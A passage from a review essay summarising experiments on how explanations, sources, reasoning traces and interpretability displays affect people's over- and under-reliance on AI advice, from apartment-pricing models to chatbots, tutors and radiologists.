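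This time, however, people with a clear model corrected its errors as well as everyone else. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two possible reasons. The first was that people who had already priced an apartment themselves had noticed its odd layout, whereas in the earlier experiments the numbers in the formula had distracted participants from it. The second was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the earlier experiments, people's guesses of the model's output stayed on the screen while they gave their own estimates, so those who could accurately guess an inflated prediction had an inflated number in front of them.

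The fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the guessing step, which removed this source of anchoring. It used only the two-feature model. Half the participants saw a message in red noting that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The table gives the average estimates for two invented apartments, each with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

| | Model's prediction | Clear model | Black box |
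|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet, no message | $1.5 million | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| 726 square feet, message | $1.5 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet, no message | $1.1 million | $1.03 million | $0.92 million |
| 350 square feet, message | $1.1 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the message about the apartment, the estimates of people who saw the formula were again about $110,000 closer to the model's mistaken prediction than those of people who didn't see it. With the message, this gap disappeared for the larger apartment and was no longer significant for the smaller one. Among people who saw the formula, the one-sentence message lowered estimates by $140,000 to $160,000, more than hiding the formula would have.

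The researchers concluded that the formula had overloaded people's attention, which is one of the four predictions in the previous section. The results fit this explanation well, but the experiments didn't record where people looked. Alternatively, a price may seem better justified when the reader can see how it adds up, and a warning could remove that impression too. In a small preliminary experiment, people who had seen the two-feature formula began to give estimates close to the model's before they saw its prediction. They had apparently learned how the model priced apartments, and may also have learned its mistake about bathrooms.

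People's stated confidence in a model did not reliably predict how closely they followed it. In the first experiment, people with the clear two-feature model were more confident in its predictions than people with the eight-feature black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but followed it no more closely. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was not significant.

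All four experiments tested lay people on one task, with a formula simple enough to print on the screen. They show that people can predict what a model will do and still fail to notice when it is wrong. The experiments didn't test how professional valuers, who would be suspicious of three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment, would use the formula.

### Explaining an AI that is no better than its users

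The apartment model was much more accurate than the people it advised. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that this was also true of earlier experiments in which explanations had seemed to help. In one of them, Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with help from an AI that was right 87% of the time. When an AI is that much more accurate than people, they can raise their scores just by following it more often.

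In an experiment that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed, Bansal and colleagues picked questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were favourable, or answered 20 law-school logic questions. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. About 100 people completed each version of each task. Those judging reviews earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not reach by copying the AI.

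Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, which for the reviews highlighted the words that contributed most to the recommendation. Another version also highlighted the evidence for the opposite recommendation, and an adaptive version did so only when the AI's confidence was low.

One of the researchers wrote the explanations for the logic questions because no automatic method could produce sensible ones. For correct answers, the researcher shortened the explanations in a preparation book, and for wrong answers, the researcher made up an argument in the same style. These texts were arguments for an answer, and no one could have learned from them how the AI had reached it.

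On the beer reviews, people alone scored 0.82 and the AI alone 0.84. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 0.89, and people who also saw the evidence for the recommendation scored 0.88. On all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone. No type of explanation led to significantly better scores than showing the recommendation and confidence without one.

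The confidence score was hard to improve on because it separated the AI's mistakes from its correct answers fairly well. When the researchers split each set of reviews at the AI's median confidence, seven of its eight mistakes fell in the less confident half. Someone who read those 25 reviews carefully and accepted the AI's verdict on the rest would have accepted only one mistake without checking it. Of the 90 participants whose comments mentioned the score, 24 described a similar rule, in which they trusted the AI less below a cut-off such as 85%. This AI's raw scores matched its accuracy poorly and the researchers had to correct them first, so other systems' scores may be less useful.

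### What explanations changed when the AI was right or wrong

Total scores barely differed, but the explanations changed what people did. On the beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw an explanation supporting the AI's answer did better than those who saw only its confidence when the AI was right, and worse when it was wrong. We would expect these results if explanations mainly raise trust.

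A fall in under-reliance and a rise in over-reliance can easily cancel out in the total score. Suppose an explanation leads each person to accept one more of the AI's 42 correct verdicts on beer reviews and one more of its 8 wrong ones. Their total score stays the same, but under-reliance falls by about 2 percentage points and over-reliance rises by more than 12.

For book reviews, however, highlighting the evidence for the AI's verdict improved accuracy on the AI's mistakes by about 5% compared with showing only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this was because most people could spot these mistakes without help. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so they could see the AI fail on easy cases and begin to discount it. In a sample of participants' comments, 30% of those who judged book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with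 23% for beer reviews and 11% for the logic questions.

Showing people the evidence for both verdicts made them less likely to agree with the AI when its confidence was low, as intended, but didn't significantly raise their scores. The AI was still right on about 18 of the 25 beer reviews where it was less confident. People who doubted it more on all 25 would also reject right answers, so they needed some way to identify the seven or so it got wrong.

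On the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw adaptive explanations prepared by a person found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. But the group with explanations did not make significantly more accurate decisions. Of the comments the researchers analysed, 138 mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning. Some participants used the highlights to read faster.

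### Making an answer cheap to check

In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues replied to these results, arguing that explanations help only when they make checking easier. They suspected that the reviews in Bansal's experiment were too easy for an explanation to save any work, and that the arguments about the logic questions were too hard to follow. In five experiments with 731 people in total, they varied the difficulty of the task, the effort of checking and the reward for a right answer.

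Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time, about as often as people did on their own. For some participants it also drew its path through the maze, and whenever its answer was wrong, the path crossed a wall.

Drawing the path made no detectable difference to over-reliance on mazes of 10 by 10 squares. The researchers found no clear effect on 25-by-25 mazes either, although they had expected the path to help. On 50-by-50 mazes, where a drawn path saves the most work, it reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate.

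The form of the explanation also mattered. When the researchers wrote the path as a list of moves (left, up, right and so on), people accepted about as many wrong answers as they did with no explanation. The list contained the same information as the drawing, but readers had to trace it through the maze one step at a time.

The researchers also tried to make the errors as obvious as possible. In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and over-reliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw this version, so the exact figure means little, but the result suggests that people seldom accept an answer they can see is wrong. Much like the red message about bathrooms, the blue line pointed out the cases that needed attention.

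People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. This suggests that over-reliance isn't simply a bias people can't help. It is also a reason for caution about experiments that pay everyone the same regardless of accuracy. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's participants, for example, had no financial reason to work through the formula.

The last experiment measured how much people valued an explanation. Participants could earn 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's answer, or fewer credits for doing it with an explanation as well. The researchers raised the lower offer when a participant turned it down and reduced it when the participant took it, to estimate the amount at which the participant would accept either option. People gave up more credits for explanations that saved them more work. They gave up about 17 more for a drawn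 path on a medium maze than on an easy one, and about 19 more for a drawn path than for a written one.

These results support the view that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because every wrong answer came with a visible fault, and few explanations of real models expose errors so reliably. The experiments also provide little evidence about understanding an AI system. The drawn path helped people understand the proposed solution, but it could not describe how a model worked, because no real model produced the answers. The researchers also spread the errors evenly over short, medium and long paths so that participants would not notice a pattern in them.

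### When several answers look plausible

In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) at LMU Munich and a nearby research institute studied decisions that are difficult because several answers look plausible. In a maze, by contrast, a patient person can find the one right exit, however large the maze is.

In one experiment, 200 people read short biographies and decided whether each described a teacher, a professor, a physician, a surgeon or a psychologist. All of them saw an AI's prediction, and 97 also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against it. Each person judged 19 biographies with the AI's help, and the AI was right on 14 of them. Participants did not learn how accurate the AI was or whether their own answers were right.

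Zhang and colleagues measured the difficulty of a biography by how much people disagreed about it when they had no AI. If *a* is the share who chose the most popular answer, then

difficulty = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) / 0.8.

With five professions to choose from, at least 20% of people must choose the most popular one. The difficulty score is therefore 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the answers divide evenly. It is 0.2 if 84% of people choose the same profession, and 0.5 if 60% do.

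People accepted more of the AI's mistakes as the biographies became harder. On the easiest biographies, people who saw the highlights accepted fewer mistakes than those who didn't, but this difference shrank with difficulty and reversed on the hardest ones. Even on easy biographies, people with highlights chose the AI's wrong answer more often than people who had no AI.

This result differs from that of the maze experiments, in which explanations helped only with the hardest mazes, because the check is difficult for a different reason. A path through a wall is wrong no matter who looks at it or how large the maze is. But suppose an AI classifies someone as a physician and highlights the word "patients". A reader who has already seen that the person performs operations can tell that the AI has missed something. If a reader can't decide between physician and surgeon, the highlight doesn't help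 them choose.

The evidence for this pattern is moderate. It comes from 14 biographies on which the AI was wrong, most of middling difficulty. The decline in the effect was statistically significant for agreement with the AI's mistakes (*p* = 0.039) but not for accuracy (*p* = 0.118). Still, the pattern matches the result for book reviews, where explanations helped people with mistakes that most could have spotted anyway. These highlights may be most useful when people make many simple decisions, such as in clear-cut content moderation cases, where they know the answer but may not be paying attention.

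### Making people think before they see the advice

A designer can change when people see an explanation instead of improving the explanation itself. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 people who answered questions about the nutrients in photographed meals. Some participants had to make their own decision before they saw the AI's, some had to wait for its advice, and some saw it only if they asked. The researchers compared these designs, which they called cognitive forcing functions, with ordinary explanations that appeared straight away.

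The forcing functions reduced over-reliance more than the ordinary explanations did. But Vasconcelos and colleagues note that the forcing functions also made people less likely to accept the AI's correct answers. Participants tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than others.

Forcing people to think first therefore seems to change how often they rely on an AI more than it improves their choice of which answers to accept. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of predictions about defendants suggested the same for people who estimated first. In the apartment experiments, however, seeing the model's formula no longer made people worse at correcting its errors if they had priced every apartment before they saw the model. An early estimate may help most when people can spot the error just by looking at the case.

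### Factory workers and radiologists

Nearly all participants in these experiments were online workers paid a few dollars to do an unfamiliar task. By contrast, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations on people who inspect images for a living.

At a Siemens factory, the workers of one shift each looked at 200 images of electronic products and judged whether each product had a defect. They made 9,600 judgements, which implies 48 workers. In the other experiment, 113 American radiologists each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw a score from 0 to 100 for how likely the image was to be free of defects or lesions. Some, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the image that most influenced the score.

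Senoner and colleagues measured performance mainly by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a person catches and the share of sound items the person passes. Someone who passes everything therefore scores 50%, however rare defects are. The table shows their other results recast as over-reliance and under-reliance.

| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heatmap |
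|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Over-reliance (wrong AI verdicts accepted) | 13.6% | 3.1% | 42.3% | 49.2% |
| Under-reliance (right AI verdicts rejected) | 6.5% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% |

With heatmaps, the factory workers accepted fewer of the model's wrong verdicts and rejected fewer of its right ones, which none of Bansal's explanations had achieved on the beer reviews. They also caught 93% of the defects, compared with 82% for workers who saw only the score. Both groups took about five seconds per image.

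The radiologists instead improved because heatmaps led them to agree more often with the AI, which was much better than they were at recognising healthy lungs. They accepted more of its right verdicts but also more of its wrong ones, as explanations had led people to do with the beer reviews. Both groups of radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole improvement came from X-rays without lesions. The published figures imply that radiologists correctly cleared about 68% of these X-rays with the score alone and 77% with heatmaps. The AI by itself cleared about 93%.

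The results probably differed because the factory workers could check the heatmap more easily than the radiologists could. The workers had a picture of an intact product beside each image, so they could compare the marked spot with it and see whether a part was missing. A radiologist looking at a marked shadow may still not know whether it is a lesion. In ease of checking, the factory task resembles the maze, and the X-ray task resembles the harder biographies.

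In Senoner's experiments, heatmaps improved performance in both workplaces, which changes the conclusion one might have drawn in 2021. The comparison was as demanding as Bansal's, because people without heatmaps also saw a score that reflected the AI's certainty. People with heatmaps scored slightly above the AI alone, which reached 95.6% in the factory and 82.2% on the X-rays. But nobody in either experiment worked without an AI, so we can't tell whether people and AI together did better than either would have done alone.

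### What the pooled results leave out

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 to estimate the average effect. To combine tasks with different scoring, the paper expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

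People working with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), so the typical combination fell short of complementary performance. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to this shortfall.

The average of −0.23 combines two opposite results. Adding the AI improved people's performance by 0.46 when they were better than the AI alone, but adding a person reduced the AI's performance by 0.54 when the AI alone was better. An average over such experiments therefore depends heavily on how many used an AI that was better than its users. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI's answer over their own.

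The finding about explanations also averages over very different kinds of explanation. In the maze task, a drawn path reduced over-reliance, but a written list of moves did not. Opposite changes in behaviour can also offset each other in the total score, as they did for the beer reviews.

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, pooled 90 studies of the link between explanations and trust. They found a moderate positive correlation and concluded that explainability is only one of several things that affect trust. The correlation supports one part of the popular claim, that people tend to trust a system more when it is more explainable.

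A correlation between understanding and trust can't show whether users trust a model the right amount. It would be positive whether trust rose equally for good and bad models or only for good ones. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were more confident in the model. For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the model's mistaken prediction.

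## Experiments with explanations and visible reasoning from chatbots

Chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked, whereas the researchers who built the apartment model could choose whether to show people its formula. Someone who asks a chatbot whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo gets a yes or no followed by several sentences of supporting detail. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) think this habit probably comes from training. Developers tune the models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer longer ones.

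A chatbot's explanation gives reasons for its answer, but it doesn't necessarily describe how the model produced that answer. A heatmap is at least calculated from the model it explains, whereas a chatbot can write a fluent argument for either answer to a yes-or-no question. To prepare an experiment, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT why the right answer to each question was correct and then why the wrong answer was correct, and they got a usable explanation both times.

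### Mistaking an argument for a cause

Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people think aloud while they used ChatGPT to answer three questions each. Nine took its explanations as more or less faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. Some got this impression from step-by-step maths solutions, and others from the cited sources. A few participants, mostly those with technical knowledge, rejected the idea. One thought that training had simply taught ChatGPT to write text that looks like an explanation.

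In their experiment on false trust, Palod and colleagues asked people after each problem whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Some had seen the reasoning trace, the intermediate text that the model DeepSeek R1 wrote before answering. Others had seen an argument for the answer that a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote afterwards. The trace is more likely to describe how R1 reached its answer, although Palod and colleagues cite evidence that models don't always follow their own traces. Yet people said the trace had helped them understand in only 56.5% of cases, compared with 83% for the argument.

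A good argument for an answer is a reason to accept that answer, while a good account of how the system works would also be a reason to trust it on the next question. Users who mistake the argument for such an account may therefore trust the system too widely.

Kim's 16 participants rarely disagreed with ChatGPT. They ended up agreeing with its first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and in nine of the 13 where it was wrong. They then tried the questions again with follow-up prompts, for example by asking for a step-by-step explanation or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. Their answers changed in only three of the 47 cases, though their confidence rose in 19 and fell in eight.

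Checking a source helped more. Over both attempts, participants reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of these cases they had looked at its sources. One participant had to calculate how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and the participant accepted its answer until they found the mistake by checking the sources.

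### Explanations, sources and contradictions

To separate these influences, Kim and colleagues ran an experiment with 308 American adults and registered their analysis plan before collecting data. Each participant answered eight factual questions with help from an invented chatbot called Theta, which was right on four of them. Theta's answer came alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both. The table shows the share of participants who accepted Theta's answer.

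| | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations alone raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by almost 5. Sources alone raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points but lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10.

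Kim and colleagues deliberately picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's errors often matched what participants already believed. This explains why people accepted bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones. It also made over-reliance unusually high throughout, so the differences between columns are more informative than the levels.

Participants also rated how well Theta had justified its answers, on a scale from 1 to 7. Without sources, explanations of right answers averaged 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers averaged 5.51. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. After a wrong answer alone, 65% wanted to ask one, compared with 28% after a wrong answer with an explanation.

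Whether people do better with explanations or sources depends on how accurate the chatbot is. Theta was right only half the time, much less often than other chatbots of its day. At that accuracy, people got 52.6% of the questions right with sources alone and 47.7% with explanations alone. If they accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates from a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would score 69.2% with sources and 72.1% with explanations. The two scores would be equal at about 75% accuracy. Adding sources to an explanation would help at any accuracy, because people accepted slightly more right answers and fewer wrong ones when they had both.

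Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one source got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open any. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with. Nearly two thirds of them still stuck with the wrong answer, although the sources were real and mostly accurate. Irrelevant or invented sources would presumably help less, and could make an answer look better supported than it is.

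Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. This is weaker evidence than the result for sources, because the contradictions arose by chance in three questions that may have differed from the others in other ways.

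### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

Whereas Kim's participants could open a link to check a fact, Palod and colleagues studied what explanations do when people have no practical way to check the answer. They gave 125 high school graduates eight problems each in maths, physics or chemistry from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The AI answered four of the eight correctly. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

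One group of 25 participants saw only the answers. A second group also saw the full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of it, which is closer to what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users. A fourth group read an argument for the answer, and a fifth read arguments for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements |
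|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' data, false trust (the share of accepted answers that were wrong) was highest among people who saw no explanation. This doesn't support their conclusion that traces, summaries and one-sided arguments increase false trust. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points and of right answers by almost 14. People who saw the trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and no more wrong ones.

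The two-sided version had the lowest false trust and tied with the trace for the most correct judgements. It lowered acceptance of wrong answers and raised acceptance of right answers, each by about 7 points. Someone who can't solve a problem has little basis for questioning a well-written argument for the answer. If they also see an objection, one that looks weak makes the answer seem more reliable, and one that looks strong gives them a reason to doubt it. Palod and colleagues compare this to peer review, where reviewers list a paper's strengths and weaknesses and someone else decides.

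These differences are small for groups of 25. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the standard error of the difference between two groups is around 7 points, as large as the gap between the two-sided version and no explanation. The idea is promising but needs to be tested in a much larger experiment.

The false trust rates also depend on the AI being right only half the time. If the AI were right on 90% of the problems, and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as they did in the experiment, false trust would fall to between 7% and 9% in every group. The trace and two-sided groups would also no longer tie for most correct judgements. The trace group would judge 72% of answers correctly and the two-sided group 66%, because the objections led people to reject more right answers.

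The effect of explanations also varied with prior knowledge. On problems that participants thought they could answer at once, those who saw no explanation judged 80% of the AI's answers correctly, compared with just over 60% for those who saw the trace or the two-sided arguments. On problems they couldn't solve, participants judged 47% correctly without an explanation and 57% to 59% with the trace, the summary or the two-sided arguments. The first comparison is uncertain because few participants claimed to know an answer at once. Perhaps the extra text distracts people who could have checked the answer themselves.

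### Flaws that readers miss

A flawed explanation can warn people about a wrong answer only if they notice the flaw. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed 800 online workers one case each: a picture and a short text describing a moral situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the reasoning behind the verdict. The researchers had altered some of the reasoning by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail that was in neither the picture nor the text. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

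| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers can point to a contradiction or an invented detail, but to notice a missing step they have to work out what should have been there. Park and colleagues also examined the unaltered reasoning of six recent models and found that missing steps were the most common fault, affecting roughly 56% to 68% of explanations. Some of these gaps may be harmless because readers can fill in obvious steps. When given the same error-finding task, the six models also had the most trouble with missing steps.

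People who missed an error agreed with the verdict and trusted the system about as much as people who had read sound reasoning. Those who spotted one gave much lower ratings, with trust averaging 1.99 instead of 3.12. Perhaps people look less closely at reasoning when they like the conclusion, or perhaps they like the conclusion less once they have found an error, but the experiment can't show which.

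Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the explanations, using phrases such as "without doubt" in some and words such as "perhaps" in others. Participants reported errors in 40.5% of the confident explanations, 47% of the neutral ones and 50.4% of the hesitant ones. Their agreement and trust hardly changed, so a trust questionnaire would not have shown that a confident tone made people less critical.

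Everyone in this experiment had to answer a direct question about errors, which probably made them read more carefully. The experiment also did not measure what people would do based on a verdict, and moral cases often have no agreed right answer.

### Laying the reasoning out differently

Organising a chatbot's reasoning better might make its flaws easier to find. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested six formats on 50 people recruited in university classes. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved the same arithmetic, factual and logic problems in every format, and the researchers kept only the problems it got right in all six. They then planted a single error in some of the solutions and asked participants to find it.

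| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on sound reasoning | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Majority vote over several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

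The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was one of the worst for finding errors. Plain steps did best on both measures. When asked which format made errors easiest to locate, more people chose the series of smaller problems than any other. They found most of the errors in it, but they also saw nonexistent errors in it more often than in any other format.

The false alarm rates are based on few cases. Each format had at most 50 judgements, split between sound and flawed solutions, so the gap between 7.7% and 20.8% is probably a difference of about three false alarms. The differences in locating errors are larger, but the comparison is uneven because only two of the formats had errors planted in the factual problems. Lim and colleagues also can't tell which format best protects people from wrong answers, because every original answer was right.

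Reasoning traces pose a further problem because they can run to thousands of words. In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) built a tool that uses a second AI model to divide a trace into phases and summarise each one. The user sees the summaries as nested blocks or on a timeline and can click through to the original text. Eighteen people used both displays and the raw text, with a different trace for each format.

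Participants described the model's strategy somewhat better with either display than with the raw text (a median score of 1.5 out of 2, compared with 1). They found the work less demanding, and 17 of the 18 preferred one of the displays. They also estimated far more accurately how much of the trace the model had spent checking its work, but the displays showed that figure.

Participants became no better at judging whether the answer was right. Seventeen of 18 judged it correctly with the raw text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The problems were too easy to reveal a difference. One problem was to find the total number of clips sold by someone who sold 48 in April and half as many in May. Felder and colleagues therefore have evidence that people can understand a trace better, but not that this improves their reliance on the answer. They also don't claim that the trace describes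 the model's underlying computation.

### Tutors, laypeople and doctors

A persuasive explanation will help people who doubt an AI too much and harm those who already accept whatever it tells them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 laypeople in *AI Knows Best?*. Participants judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for instance by praising effort instead of ability. GPT-4 gave a verdict that was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also gave its reasons in writing, highlighted the parts of the praise it judged effective, or did both.

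Written reasons led people to accept more wrong verdicts and reject fewer right ones. Highlights had no detectable effect on either. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy, but tutors took 10 to 12 seconds per judgement with either kind, compared with about 6 seconds when they saw only the verdict.

When tutors saw written reasons, their over-reliance on the AI's wrong verdicts rose from 66% to 75%, and their under-reliance on its correct verdicts fell from 20.6% to 15.6%. Of every 20 verdicts, 4 were wrong and 16 were correct, so the two effects nearly cancelled out, as in the beer-review experiment, with a net gain of less than half a correct judgement per 20. The over-reliance figures overstate the AI's influence, because people working alone made the same mistakes on about half of the cases that the AI got wrong.

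Across all conditions, the laypeople were right 74.7% of the time and the tutors 71.2%. Both groups would have done better by copying the AI. The laypeople followed it more often, which helped because it was usually right, while the tutors overrode more of its correct verdicts. The tutors lacked the skill to justify their scepticism, since they were no better than the laypeople at this task when working alone, so the result should not be generalised to experts.

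Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried to show each person the explanation they needed at that moment. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms, 30 cases in a row. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw a simulated AI's recommendation and confidence, made a final decision and learned the right answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Each condition had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors.

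Trust predicted whether doctors accepted the AI's diagnosis. When doctors initially disagreed with a wrong diagnosis from the AI, they switched to it 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When they disagreed with a correct one, they rejected it 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason therefore showed an argument for the AI's answer only when trust was below 5, and reasons why the answer might be wrong only when trust was above 8. When trust was low, the supporting arguments reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31%, depending on the task. The counterarguments reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% when trust was high. Final decisions became more accurate in both cases. Showing the same explanations all the time worked less well, and constant supporting arguments made the doctors less accurate. People may stop reading explanations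 closely if they see them every time, or stop trusting them after a few misleading ones.

Part of the benefit may have come from slowing people down. Participants who saw a supporting argument had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. In a separate test, a 10-second pause with no explanation also reduced over-reliance when trust was high. A message that the AI was thinking, shown before its answer when trust was low, did not help.

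The approach also worked with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, which answered each science question ten times and recommended the majority answer. When a participant's trust was low, the assistant showed the reasoning from an attempt that had reached that answer. When trust was high, it showed the reasoning from an attempt that had reached the other answer, if there was one. Under-reliance at moments of low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%, and over-reliance at moments of high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%.

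An ordinary chatbot has no measure of how much its user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the history of each session, such as how often the AI had recently been right, but none of their methods reliably detected when trust was high or low. A designer would have to keep asking users to rate their trust, as the researchers did after every case. In everyday use, people also seldom learn immediately whether an answer was right, so their trust may change less, or for worse reasons.

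### Displays of a model's internal state

Nearly all the explanations in these experiments were text written by a language model. Some researchers instead read information from the numbers inside a model while it runs. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, found that the internal state of a widely used open model contained information about its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They built a dashboard that displays the model's estimates of these traits beside the chat and updates them during the conversation.

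Users can also change the chatbot's assumptions about them. Suppose a chatbot recommends a cheap holiday, and the dashboard shows that the chatbot assumed the user is poor. If the user changes this setting and the recommendation changes too, they learn something about why the chatbot gave its first answer. Users can't run this test with a written explanation. In a user study, participants liked seeing the internal state, felt more in control and found that it helped them expose biased behaviour.

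*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review of research into the inner workings of neural networks, suggests that such displays might help users trust a chatbot the right amount, spot its errors and see warnings when features linked to safety become active. Several existing tools are for specialists, such as Neuronpedia, an open platform where researchers can look up the features inside a model.

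Two later projects brought the idea to ordinary users. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) describes an interface that shows users the chatbot's own state instead of its assumptions about them. It mainly found that this helped people judge more accurately how the chatbot's behaviour drifted during a conversation. This improved their mental model of the system, which none of the written explanations above was designed to do. *DimSteer* (2026) turns patterns in a model's internal state into sliders for adjusting the style of a text. Its study had 16 people revise drafts with the sliders and with ordinary written instructions, and measured effort, sense of control and preference.

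It is harder to test whether displays like these help users spot more errors. A user who sees that a chatbot has classified them as a child can understand why its answer is so simple, but still has to check whether the answer is true.

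## Experiments that taught people how an AI behaves

A user may learn little about a system's next answer from an explanation of the last one. Some researchers have therefore taught people about a system in advance, or let them learn from its mistakes, and then watched how they used it. These experiments test the popular claim most directly because they measure or change the user's mental model.

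### Learning where a system fails

In *Tell me more?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) taught people how a music recommender chose songs. The participants quickly formed accurate mental models of it, and those whose models improved most were more likely to get the recommender working to their satisfaction. Music suits this kind of teaching because listeners can adjust the recommender and hear whether the change worked.

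*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar result from Gero and colleagues (2020), who found that players who judged their AI partner's abilities more accurately won a cooperative game more often. Neither result shows that accurate beliefs caused the success, since attentive people may both learn more about a system and play better.

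In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) designed a game that players could win only by learning when the AI made mistakes (its "error boundary"). Objects of different shapes, sizes and colours moved along an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin classified each one as defective or sound. The rule for defects was random, so players couldn't judge the objects themselves. If they accepted Marvin's answer, they earned 4 cents when it was right and lost 16 cents when it was wrong. They could also press a button that gave the correct answer but earned them nothing.

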